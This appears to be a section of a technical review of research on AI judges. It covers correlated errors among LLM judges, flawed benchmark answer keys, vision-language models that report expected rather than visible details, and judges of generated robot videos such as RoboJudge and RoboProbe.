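The models in these comparisons are now old. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer ones as judges. Each judge chose the better of two responses to a prompt, and the researchers compared its choice with a reference label. They used 400 pairs from RewardBench, a general test of such judgments, and 300 pairs about safety from PKU-SafeRLHF. An error correlation of 0 means that two judges err independently, and 1 means that they always err together.

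| Judges | RewardBench: average accuracy | RewardBench: error correlation | PKU-SafeRLHF: average accuracy | PKU-SafeRLHF: error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 65% | 0.29 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 65% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 71% | 0.60 |

The three judges from rival companies were the most accurate and the most alike in their errors. On RewardBench, they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across all six frontier models, pairs from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models, so using models from different companies did not measurably reduce the correlation.

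These correlations give a rough estimate of how often a second judge will miss the first one's errors. If two judges are each wrong on 8% of pairs and their errors correlate at 0.56, the second will repeat about 60% of the first one's errors, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. The frontier judges' errors correlated at only 0.07 with those of the open-weight judges, but a judge with that correlation and 66% accuracy would still repeat about 45% of a frontier judge's errors and dispute about a third of its correct verdicts.

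Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for difficulty, and the correlation between frontier judges on RewardBench barely changed (0.465 before, 0.467 after). This is weaker support than it looks, because they measured difficulty by how well the small open-weight judges did, and those judges find different pairs hard (the correlation is 0.07).

Other studies mostly agree. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges in a panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave the same confident wrong answers to science questions, but with only 12 such questions, the excess over chance was not statistically significant.

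A judge from a second company can still catch errors that the first company's judge misses. In *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), a study of computer-written chess commentary, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified factual errors that GPT-5.4 had accepted, including some in GPT-5.4's own commentary. But the two judges ranked the commentators in the same order. GPT-5.4 also rejected some valid claims because it misread the output of a chess tool, so not every disagreement between the judges meant that one of them had caught a real error.

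### Shared text and shared teachers

The simplest explanation for these shared mistakes is that companies train on much of the same public web. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that large training corpora contain many factual errors, which base models may repeat. A misconception that appears on thousands of pages will reach every company that collects those pages.

A small comparison by Goel and colleagues suggests that web text only partly explains why models make the same mistakes. They compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions further trained on example instructions and responses. Falcon3 comes both as a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, and as a Mamba model, which has a different architecture.

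| Pair | CAPA, base versions | CAPA, instruction-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.17 |

The base models from different companies were barely more alike than independent models. After instruction tuning, the Falcon transformer and Llama were about four times as similar as before. Goel and colleagues think this is probably because the companies tuned on similar instruction datasets. If a strong model wrote many of the responses in such a dataset, every model tuned on it will pick up some of the strong model's errors, even if the companies involved have no dealings with each other or with the strong model's maker.

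That is still a conjecture, because the comparison does not trace any particular error to a shared dataset. Tuning may also make a model more certain of its answers, and CAPA rises with certainty even if the answers stay the same, as in the two-question example above. Preference training alone doesn't seem to be the cause. When Hossain and colleagues trained three open models with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153.

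*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors among judges of two different kinds and lists several more possible causes. All the judges may read a rubric too literally, miss conventions that the human raters never wrote down, or give top marks too rarely. The paper's data cannot show whether the errors come from these causes, from shared training, or from disagreement among the raters.

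### Shared errors that are not errors

Some "errors" are correct answers to questions with a wrong or ambiguous key. Good models will all disagree with a wrong key, and a study that trusts the key records a shared mistake. The effect is much larger for good models than for poor ones. Suppose 4% of the labels in a two-option test are wrong and the judges' real errors are completely independent:

| Real error rate of each judge | Measured error rate | Measured error correlation |
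|---|---|---|
| 33% | 34% | 0.02 |
| 4% | 7.7% | 0.46 |

A few bad labels could thus create much of the pattern in the RewardBench results, where only the more accurate judges look correlated. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels made little difference, but they report this for the open-weight judges, which flipped labels should affect least.

Bad labels can explain less of the HELM result. HELM uses the MMLU question set, and *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) matched 373 MMLU questions to an expert review that had found 9 of them (2.4%) flawed. If two models are both wrong on 20% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, removing 2.4% of the test would lower their agreement rate only to about 55%, even if they agreed on every question removed.

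Mislabelled items can make up a far higher share of the errors that strong models still make. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) checked ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult images, using corrected labels for some images and the verdicts of two AI judges for the others. For the five most accurate models, 42% to 48% of the errors fell on images flagged as mislabelled. Labelling errors also spread, because developers build new tests from old ones. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used the answers of 114 models to find suspect labels in seven benchmarks, and traced some of the errors to older datasets that the benchmarks had copied unchanged.

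In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models answered medical questions. On 94 of the questions, no model's answer matched the answer key, and at least eight models chose the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5 audited the keys without seeing the models' answers, and a second AI reviewer tried to defend each key that Claude flagged. The reviewer stopped defending 59 of the 94 keys. An auditor that shares the twelve models' false beliefs would also reject a correct key, so doctors need to check the 59, and the team has released the flagged questions for that purpose.

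The number of label errors confirmed depends heavily on which model does the auditing. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 label errors in a test of preferences. Models from at least two of three companies agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on only 38, mainly because some were stricter about calling a label wrong.

Even a careful reading of individual questions sometimes leaves it unclear whether models made the same mistake. *LLMs as a Jury* counts four GPQA questions as genuine shared errors, but on one of them all four models gave an energy per mole, while the answer key gives the same quantity per gram.

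### From answer keys to generated video

All these studies compare models that do the same job, either answering questions or judging answers. A world model and its judge do different jobs, so a figure such as 60% does not measure the share of a world model's defects that a judge will miss. In Bagel, which generates and interprets images with one network, the two abilities failed together only slightly more often than expected by chance within each type of question.

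On a multiple-choice test, two models share an error only if they pick the same wrong option. A judge watching a video can miss the generator's error without making the same error itself, so the multiple-choice figures could understate the problem. They could also overstate it, because spotting a visible defect may be easier than working out a correct answer.

The results apply better when two vision-language models judge the same clip. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) tested three models on MMStar, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with 26% to 27% when the answers were shuffled between questions. Shuffling removes the effect of tempting wrong options as well as any real similarity between the models, so this comparison has the same weakness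 as the one on HELM. On 8.9% of the questions, all usable answers matched each other but contradicted the answer key, which is probably wrong in some of these cases.

For video, wrong answer keys seem to be a smaller part of the problem. *Video-Index* (2026) traced the causes of 6,863 failures on tests of video understanding and attributed 5% to labels. It kept 35 tests for detailed analysis, and on 30 of them the largest category was language priors, meaning answers based more on the wording of the question than on the footage. Models from different companies learn these priors from largely the same text, so a second judge from another company may well make the same guess about a clip without properly using the footage.

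## Vision-language models that report what they expect to see

A vision-language model can answer a question about a picture without properly using the picture, because the language model that writes the answer has learned a lot about the world from text. An image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each one into a list of numbers. An adapter converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then writes its answer one token at a time, using the question and the converted picture.

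A defect can get lost at two points in this process. The encoder may discard it. According to *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), most open models of the time used CLIP, an encoder that learned by matching pictures to their captions, and captions seldom mention which way a dog is facing. Or the language model may receive the detail and still write the more likely answer. Its training text often mentions that dogs have four legs, so "four" is a probable answer to a question about how many legs a dog has, and a weak signal from the picture may not change that.

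### Objects that usually appear together

Researchers first studied this problem as object hallucination, in which a model reports an object that the picture does not contain. *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities* (2025) traces its measurement back to CHAIR, a 2018 method that counts nonexistent objects in captions. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced POPE, which tests models with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?"

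Half of POPE's questions are about absent objects. *Nullu* (2024) explains that these are picked at random, from the most common objects, or from objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture. With the last method, a photo of a plate and a knife might lead to a question about a fork, and a model that relies on which objects usually appear together will say yes. Researchers still use the test, for instance in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026).

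The POPE team also compared models' answers with their captions. One model said yes when asked about each of the 664 objects it had mentioned in its captions. Another said yes to 961 of the 1,034 it had mentioned. The team counts this as evidence that POPE is reliable. It also suggests that a model may be poor at catching errors in its own descriptions, although many of the objects were presumably real.

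### Counting legs on altered animals

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang et al., 2025) tested models on altered pictures, using neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" For one set of pictures, Gemini 2.0 Flash drew familiar animals from the side and then added a leg to each. After people removed the poor images, 91 animals remained: 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. Other sets showed shoe logos with an extra stripe, flags missing a star, or game boards with an extra row.

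The five models in the main test were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. On 66 unaltered images, all five answered every question correctly. The team later added GPT-5 to the test on altered images.

| Subject | Average accuracy of the five models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| Logos | 6.1% | 15.0% |
| Flags | 9.3% | 25.8% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% | 84.7% |
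| Game boards | 2.3% | 18.2% |
| Patterned grids | 22.4% | 18.2% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% | 48.5% |
| All subjects | 17.1% | 30.7% |

The overall figures overstate the models' performance because the optical illusion questions have yes-or-no answers, and half of those images are the original illusions, for which the usual answer is correct. Without the optical illusion row, the five models average 11.4%.

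Most of the errors gave the number that the normal version of the subject would have had, rather than a random miscount. This was true of 75.7% of answers across all subjects and 94.1% of wrong answers about animals. People who saw an animal for two seconds counted its legs almost perfectly.

Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o made the photographic images, but the results do not support the idea that related models share a blind spot for them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0% on the animals, as did Claude Sonnet 3.7, which comes from a company that made neither generator. The models also did badly on flags and game boards, which the team drew with code.

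GPT-5 counts chess pieces well but still misses nearly every extra leg. Grok 4, which the team also added, scored 17.7% overall, about the same as the older models. For both newer models, the published scores for game boards and patterned grids are identical, which looks like a copying error. The newest models tested are from 2025, and several generations have followed, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

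### Where the extra leg gets lost

To find out whether the encoder or the language model was at fault, Vo and colleagues examined LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model that joins a CLIP-type encoder called SigLIP to a Qwen2 language model. A simple classifier trained only on the encoder's output told four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.3% accuracy. A similar classifier trained on the language model's last layer was 89.1% accurate. The full model was 49.7% accurate, no better than chance, because it answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals.

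Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder represents the extra leg and the language model overrides it. But the classifier's success may overstate how well the encoder represents the number of legs. Gemini made the five-legged pictures by editing four-legged ones, so if the four-legged examples were unedited, the classifier could have learned to recognise traces of editing. The full model was also only 65.5% accurate at telling four plain rectangles from five, and rectangles have no usual number, so some of its errors come from poor counting rather than expectation.

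General warnings barely helped the larger models. Telling them to answer only from what is visible raised average accuracy by 1.9 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.7. Removing the background raised it by 21.1 points, to 38.1%, so cropping an image to the relevant part would probably improve a judge's accuracy more than a stronger warning in the prompt.

Two labelled examples and a note that the animal had an unusual number of legs raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the altered animals from 9.5% to 60.8%, but o4-mini's only from 0.2% to 8.3%. Some of o4-mini's answers contradicted the labels on the examples. The team tried this hint only on altered animals, so it may also lead GPT-4.1 to report unusual leg counts on normal ones.

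The models that did best on this task had learned to mark the position of each object before counting. Moondream, with only 2 billion parameters, scored 74.4% on the animals. Molmo-72B scored 90.1% when it marked the legs, but it often skipped that step and scored 48.9% on the animals overall. Size alone did not help, as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL gave the usual answer 67.9% of the time, compared with 52.6% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

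### Almost normal scenes

A world model learns from recordings of ordinary scenes, so most of what it generates looks ordinary. Its defects are typically small departures from normal, such as a gripper that has a third finger for a few frames or a mug whose handle changes sides. The altered images are a reasonable stand-in for these defects.

One of Vo and colleagues' questions, "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", resembles a check that a screen would make. Across all the subjects, the five models answered yes for every unaltered picture and for 75% of the altered ones, which would be their miss rate as a screen. A developer who tested them only on unaltered pictures would see perfect scores.

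A judge of generated video usually also gets the prompt, which names what the scene should contain, and this may make its judgments less accurate. In experiments, printing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above the picture lowered vision-language models' average accuracy by 4.5 points. Putting the name in the question also lowered it.

A judge that reports what it expects to see is sometimes right. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings on its badge, it often drew the usual four. A judge that reported four rings out of habit would correctly reject the image for not matching the prompt. The same habit would make it miss a defect when the generator departs from normal by accident, which is the more common problem in a simulated kitchen or street.

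### Image pairs that CLIP cannot tell apart

*Eyes Wide Shut?* examined errors that start in the encoder. The team ran pictures from two large collections through CLIP and through DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text. They looked for pairs whose representations were almost identical in CLIP but well apart in DINOv2. The cutoffs were a cosine similarity above 0.95 for CLIP and below 0.6 for DINOv2, where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. For each pair, the team then found the difference that CLIP's representations had not captured and wrote a question about it, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?"

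The resulting test has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both pictures, so random guessing earns 25%. Four human volunteers answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. GPT-4V got 38.7% of the pairs right, and Gemini also beat chance, but the other models scored below 25%. LLaVA-1.5, an open model built on CLIP, got 24.7% despite scoring 85.9 on POPE. The original LLaVA got 5.5%.

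If two pictures look the same to a model, it will tend to give the same answer for both, so it gets one wrong and receives no credit for the pair. This could explain a score that far below chance. But a language model that ignored the pictures would also score near zero, so the low score alone does not show that the encoder is responsible.

A replacement experiment gives better evidence. Retraining LLaVA with DINOv2 supplying three quarters of the image information raised its score from 5.5% to 18.7% but made it worse at following instructions. Interleaving the output of DINOv2 and the original encoder raised the score to 16.7% without weakening instruction following. The language model and the training recipe stayed the same, so the original encoder must have caused some of the errors.

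The size of the gain is less certain, because the team used DINOv2 to choose the pairs, which gives it an advantage on this test. MAE, another image-only encoder, was not used to choose them. Adding it to LLaVA-1.5 raised the score from 24.7% to 27.3%, or about four more pairs out of 150.

The team also sorted the missed details into nine types, such as orientation, counting and colour, and calculated the correlation between each model's scores on these types and CLIP's. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model's scores rise and fall exactly in step with CLIP's.

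| Model | Encoder | Correlation with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP | 0.87 |
| InstructBLIP | CLIP-based | 0.71 |
| Bard | Not public | 0.79 |
| Gemini | Not public | 0.72 |
| GPT-4V | Not public | 0.31 |

This is weaker evidence of inheritance than it appears. The closed models Bard and Gemini follow CLIP about as closely as InstructBLIP does. *Eyes Wide Shut?* suggests that CLIP's limitations affect some closed models too, but it is just as plausible that some types of detail are hard for every model. With only nine types, a correlation must also exceed roughly 0.67 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

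Later encoders of the same kind, some much larger and trained on more data, clearly improved on only two of the nine types, colour and the state of an object. A judge with a newer CLIP-type encoder may therefore still miss errors in orientation or position.

### Image generators that use CLIP

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together to give matching pictures and captions similar representations. Vision-language models use the image encoder. Image generators more often use the text encoder, to turn the prompt into numbers that guide the picture. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use only this text encoder, and FLUX.1 uses it alongside another one. DALL-E 2 instead generates its picture from a CLIP representation of an image.

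Generators can inherit errors from this component too. *Eyes Wide Shut?* cites studies in which a text encoder's failures carried over into the generated images, and others which found that CLIP treats a sentence as little more than a bag of words. Such an encoder represents "a cup on a plate" and "a plate on a cup" in much the same way.

If a generator that relies on CLIP is asked for a cup on a plate and puts the plate on top of the cup, a judge built on CLIP may not catch the error. In one study's tests of position, the original CLIP matched both pictures in a pair to the right descriptions in only 2 of 15 cases. The generator and the judge could come from different companies and still both depend on CLIP. The study did not test a generator and a judge together, so it is unknown how often both would fail on the same scene.

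Many newer generators read the prompt with a language model or a vision-language model instead, which creates the risk described earlier for Cosmos-Predict2.5 and Cosmos-Reason1.

### Judging without the image

A judge may perceive a detail and still leave it out of its verdict. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose the better of two written answers to a question about an image, and compared the choices with people's. When they removed the image, GPT-4o's accuracy on one benchmark fell from 66.5% to 65.5%, and LLaVA-1.6-34B's rose by one point. None of the six models tested lost more than 3 points on that benchmark or 5 points on a second one.

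The judges favoured whichever answer gave more detail. GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time when they preferred the other one. People preferred the more informative answer in about two thirds of cases, which raised the judges' overall accuracy. When the two kinds of case were equally common, accuracy fell to about 55%.

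In one example, a judge compares two answers to a question about the name of a park. The first correctly states that the picture does not show the name. The second gives an invented name and claims that it is on a bench. The judge prefers the second answer, but when asked the question directly, the same model responds that the name cannot be determined from the picture.

Zou and colleagues infer that judges often have the right answer available but fail to use it. They base this on a set of examples, and one of their experiments suggests that it is only partly true. When GPT-4o first wrote its own answer and then compared the candidates with it, accuracy on the misleading cases rose only from 26.3% to 31.8%. If its own answers were usually right and it relied on them, the gain should have been larger.

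Their remedy worked better. The judge corrects both candidates against the picture, merges the corrected versions, and then compares the original candidates with the result. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 75.8% overall and to 45.3% on the misleading cases, where a judge needs the picture. The latter score is still below the 50% expected from guessing.

These judges graded generated text, so they had plenty to react to. A judge of a generated clip has less text, but it often has a prompt that describes the intended result. A developer can test how much the judge relies on that prompt by rerunning it with the clip removed or replaced, much as the earlier study of medical images swapped the image.

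### Faults that 2026 judges miss

Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, tested more recent judges on both text and generated images. For the images, they had Gemini 3 Pro Image generate a good picture for each of 750 prompts and then edit in specific faults, such as a shadow pointing towards the light. People reviewed every edit and separated real faults from harmless changes. The table gives the share of faulty images that each judge failed to mark down, under three ways of judging.

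| Judge | One image, one overall score | One image, separate score for each criterion | Faulty and good image side by side, by criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.2% | 33.0% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.6% | 34.0% | 24.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1% | 42.2% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 54.8% | 46.5% | 25.9% |

In the two scoring columns, a miss means that the score did not change after the edit. A score that rose would therefore count as a detection, so the true miss rates could be higher. Harmless edits also changed the scores. Gemini's overall score changed for 53.8% of the faulty images and 45.3% of the harmless edits, so a changed score is weak evidence of a fault.

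The last column has the most encouraging results but is the least useful for screening, because it measures whether the judge picks the good version when it sees both. A developer screening a world model's output has no good version to show the judge. The judge can compare several clips to find the best one, but all of them may be faulty.

Violations of physics and common sense, the faults that matter most in a training world, were the hardest to detect in generated images, both for judges that scored one image and for judges that compared two. Judges sometimes named an error in their written explanation but left the score unchanged, although counting those cases as detections improved the results only slightly. More reasoning did not reliably help, and judges that compared images generally did worse at the highest reasoning setting than at lower ones.

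Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in most of the side-by-side tests, even though a related model from the same maker had drawn the images. That counts against a simple rule that judges miss more faults in images from their own model family. But the comparison probably favours Gemini 3.1 Pro because it wrote the instructions for the edits, so the test includes only faults that it could describe. Khan and colleagues also introduced these faults deliberately, whereas a generator's own mistakes are more likely to be ones that related models don't recognise.

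### Failures of all models and failures of a shared part

The extra-leg errors appear in models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Alibaba. A shared component is unlikely to explain all of them. A more likely cause is the text that all these companies train on, as with the language priors in tests of video understanding. Changing the method, for example by marking each leg before counting, helped more than switching to another company's model.

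The errors on CLIP's image pairs are different because some of them disappeared when the team changed the encoder. For such errors, a second judge is useful if it has a different type of encoder, regardless of who made the judge.

A developer with open models can often identify the kind of failure by giving the missed clips to two more judges, one with the same encoder and a different language model, the other with the same language model and a different encoder. If only the judges with the original encoder miss the defect, the encoder is probably the cause. If all of them miss it, the cause may be shared knowledge or the way they carry out the task.

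## Multimodal judges of generated robot videos

Unlike the five-legged animals and near-identical image pairs, which researchers designed to expose particular weaknesses, the mistakes in generated robot videos are unplanned, so a judge has to find them without knowing what kind to expect. In *RoboJudge*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 800 such videos, had people rate them, and compared the ratings with the scores of 29 AI judges.

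### Two ratings per video

Ten generators made the videos, including Google's Veo 3.1 Lite, NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano and two of Alibaba's Wan models. They made each video from a first frame and an instruction based on one of eight collections of recordings. A robot gripper performs the task in 464 videos, a human hand in 215, and a robot hand with fingers in 121.

People rated every video from 1 to 5 on physical adherence and again on instruction alignment. Physical adherence is about whether the events could happen, which includes whether the arm keeps its shape, whether objects vanish or multiply, and whether contact looks right. Raters scored it without seeing the instruction, so a video of a robot doing the wrong task flawlessly can still get a 5. Instruction alignment is about whether the correct hand or gripper acts on the correct object and reaches the goal.

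In one example, a robot moves plausibly but fails to pack an object, and the video is rated 4 and 2. In another, a human hand completes an insertion while the objects change inconsistently, and the ratings are 3 and 5. The second kind of video is worse for training because a reward model that scores only task performance, as Gemini did for SIMA 2, would reward an attempt in a faulty world.

One annotator rated each video, a second reviewed the rating, and an expert decided the final rating. None of the annotators knew which generator had made the video. By the end of their training, two annotators gave a practice video the same score 52.9% of the time and came within one point 92.1% of the time, so even a good judge will often differ from the human rating.

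### How closely the judges agree with people

Ma and colleagues mainly report the Pearson correlation between each judge's scores and human scores. The table also gives the mean squared error, which penalises a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient.

| Judge | Physical adherence: correlation | Physical adherence: squared error | Instruction alignment: correlation | Both ratings pooled: correlation |
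|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.489 | 1.36 | 0.733 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.611 | 1.95 | 0.709 | 0.630 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.505 | 1.28 | 0.655 | 0.587 |
| Seed 2.1 Lite (ByteDance) | 0.590 | 0.94 | 0.694 | 0.619 |
| PhyJudge-9B | 0.417 | 1.43 | 0.585 | 0.489 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-32B | 0.261 | 3.74 | 0.484 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.379 | 3.01 | 0.461 | 0.401 |
| RoboJudge-9B | 0.645 | 0.81 | 0.775 | 0.719 |

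PhyJudge-9B was the best of five models that other teams had trained specifically to judge generated video, but it reached only 0.42 on physical adherence. Models built for robot tasks did worse. A simple measure of frame similarity, computed with the DINO image encoder, reached 0.392, higher than 17 of the 29 judges.

The judges' squared errors are also high. Random scores from 1 to 5 have an expected squared error of 3.35 on physical adherence, and 2 of that comes from the variance of the random scores. A judge that answered 3 for every video would therefore have an error of about 1.35. Only four of the 29 judges did better.

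Gemini 3.7 Flash ranks videos fairly well but is hard to use as a screen, because it scored 65.5% of them lower than people did on physical adherence. NVIDIA's small Cosmos-Reason2-2B scored 85.8% of them higher. Correlation barely reflects this difference, but if a developer kept every video with a score of at least 4, Gemini would discard many sound videos and the Cosmos model would let most of the faulty ones through.

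Ma and colleagues trained their own judge, RoboJudge-9B, starting from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. Its pooled correlation is 0.089 higher than that of Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best commercial judge (95% confidence interval 0.061 to 0.119). On physical adherence alone, the gain is 0.034 and the interval includes zero. Part of the pooled gain comes from consistency between the two ratings, because pooling lowers the correlation of a judge that scores harshly on physics but not on instructions. When the two correlations are computed separately and then averaged, the gap is 0.05.

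### Four failures

Ma and colleagues illustrate the judges' mistakes with four videos:

- GPT-5.5 missed duplicated stickers and extra hands.
- MiMo-Embodied-7B, a model for robot tasks, missed a cloth that abruptly changed shape and hands or grippers that vanished.
- VideoScore2, one of the specialised video judges, gave credit for a completed task although the refrigerator door had stayed closed.
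- Qwen3-VL-32B reported that a bottle was in its place when it had landed beside the target pad.

In the first two cases, the prompt for physical adherence did not include the instruction, so the instruction's wording cannot have misled the judges. They may have failed to perceive the fault, or perceived the usual number of hands, as models perceived the usual number of legs on animals with extra ones. In the other two cases, the prompt gave the judges the intended outcome. A judge that relies on text is likely to answer that the door is open when the instruction is "Open the refrigerator".

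Skipped frames are probably not the main problem, because sampling more frames did not help overall. GPT-5.5's pooled correlation was 0.620 at two frames per second, 0.618 at four and 0.620 at eight. Some brief faults may still need more frames to detect.

Four selected examples cannot show how common these mistakes are or whether the judges share them. If GPT-5.5 missed the extra hands and Claude caught them, a second judge would help. The 29 judges' scores on the same 800 videos would be enough to calculate how strongly their errors correlate, but Ma and colleagues publish only each judge's agreement with people.

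### Who wrote RoboJudge-9B's lessons

RoboJudge-9B learned from 12,351 videos, of which 11,520 came from 14 generators and 831 were real recordings of successful tasks. The real recordings received a 5 on both ratings. For the generated videos, the team made the labels in three steps:

1. Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Seed 2.1 Lite each proposed scores, and the team averaged them into a draft.
2. People reviewed the draft, corrected it where they saw a mistake, and wrote short notes on the evidence.
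3. GPT-5.5 turned the notes into structured reasoning that fitted the final scores.

Averaging the models' scores dilutes a mistake that only one model makes. If the three models give a faulty video 5, 2 and 2, the draft score is 3. If all three miss the fault, the draft score is high, and only the human reviewer can catch the fault. But the reviewer has just seen that high score, and people tend to stay close to a number they have been shown.

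Suppose 1,000 training videos contain an extra hand, all three models overlook it in 400 of them, and reviewers correct 300 of those. The other 100 keep a label that is too high. In the last stage of training, RoboJudge-9B gets a reward of 1 for matching the label exactly and 0 otherwise, so in those 100 videos it earns the reward by overlooking the hand.

The third step is less risky for the scores because GPT-5.5 could not change them. But GPT-5.5 could still add details that the reviewer had not noted, and RoboJudge-9B would learn to give such reasons. RoboJudge-9B is related to GPT-5.5 through its training data and to Qwen3.5-9B through its weights, so neither of those models would be a fully independent second opinion.

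People wrote the test labels without model drafts, so these labels are cleaner. RoboJudge-9B beat all three drafting models on this test. Human corrections may have removed many of the models' errors, but averaging the three models' scores might have done as well, since an average of three judges usually beats each one. If the three models' scores had equal spread and correlated at 0.6 with one another, their average would correlate with people's ratings at about 0.65 on physical adherence and 0.76 on instruction alignment, almost exactly what RoboJudge-9B achieved. Ma and colleagues report neither the score of that average nor how often reviewers changed a draft, so it is unclear how much the human revision helped.

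The test also favours RoboJudge-9B because all ten generators appear in its training data, although the test's source clips do not overlap with the training clips. RoboJudge-9B had thousands of examples of how these generators go wrong, and the commercial judges presumably had far fewer. On VideoPhy2, an outside test of general physical common sense, RoboJudge-9B's correlation was only 0.346, though this was nearly double its base model's 0.179.

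### The missing same-maker test

The RoboJudge data could show whether judges favour videos from their own maker's generators. Google made three of the judges and the generator of 35 videos. NVIDIA made three Cosmos judges and the generator of 107 videos, and Alibaba made several Qwen judges and the Wan models that generated 179 videos. ByteDance made a judge but none of the generators, so the data cannot show whether its judge has this bias.

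The paper breaks down each judge's scores by rating, and RoboJudge-9B's scores by generator, but it has no table of different judges' scores for each generator. That table is needed for the kind of family-preference test that Mukherjee and colleagues ran on health answers. If the gap between a judge's scores and people's varies from video to video with a standard deviation of about one point, the 35 Veo videos would be enough to estimate the average gap to within a third of a point at best, and the 107 Cosmos videos to within about a fifth of a point.

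RoboJudge-9B is built on Alibaba's Qwen, but its ranking of 17 generators shows no sign of a simple preference for Alibaba's videos. It ranked one Alibaba model, Wan2.6 Flash, second and another, Wan2.2 TI2V-5B, second to last. A smaller preference cannot be ruled out without human ratings of the same videos.

For *PhyGround*, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) recruited 459 people to rate videos of everyday physics from eight generators. They tested AI judges on videos from Google's Veo 3.1. Scores from Gemini 3.1 Pro, also made by Google, averaged 6.3% lower than people's, while Claude Opus 4.7's were 14.5% higher and those of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model were 35.7% higher. So Gemini did not overrate Google's videos in absolute terms. As with the medical judges, though, it could be strict in general and still favor its maker's videos, and scores on Veo alone cannot show whether it does.

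The wording of the prompt can change a judge's scores more than any plausible preference for videos from its own maker. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave videos of fluids an average score of 1.86, while people gave them 3.57. When Lin and colleagues added specific questions about each physical law to the prompt, Gemini's average rose to 3.29. A test for same-maker preference would need to keep the prompt fixed.

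*PhyGround* also introduced PhyJudge-9B, a judge trained on seven generators and tested on Veo, which is a sounder test than one on generators it had trained on. Its average score was within 1.1% of people's, but average bias is a limited measure because errors in opposite directions cancel. On the robot videos, the same judge reached a correlation of only 0.417 on physical adherence.

### Testing one physical law at a time

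In *RoboProbe*, Yang, Ni and colleagues (2026) check five physical laws separately, using tracking and geometry to gather evidence for each, instead of asking a model for an overall verdict. They generated 761 robot videos with five generators, and two people labelled each video for violations of each law. Before discussing their differences, the two labellers agreed on 86% to 95% of videos, depending on the law.

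The check called contact fidelity looks for objects that move before anything touches them. It works like this:

1. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small vision-language model, names the object that the robot is supposed to handle.
2. SAM3, a segmentation model, outlines the object in each frame, and another model outlines the gripper or hand.
3. CoTracker3, a point tracker, follows 60 points along the object's outline. After subtracting camera motion, the program marks the frames in which the object moves.
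4. The program picks up to 12 moments when the two outlines are closest. Overlapping outlines do not prove contact, because the gripper may simply be in front of the object.
5. For each moment, Qwen3-VL-8B looks at close-up crops of three successive frames and gives probabilities for "contact" and "unclear". The moment's score is 100 × (P(contact) + ½ P(unclear)).
6. The program keeps only moments after which the object moves within 36 frames. The highest remaining score, S, measures how plausible it is that contact caused the motion.
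7. Gemini 4 Argon looks at 16 frames from the whole video and estimates the probability, a, that something moved without contact.
8. The program converts a and S to percentile ranks among all the videos and combines them:

violation score = ½ × (rank of a + 1 − rank of S)

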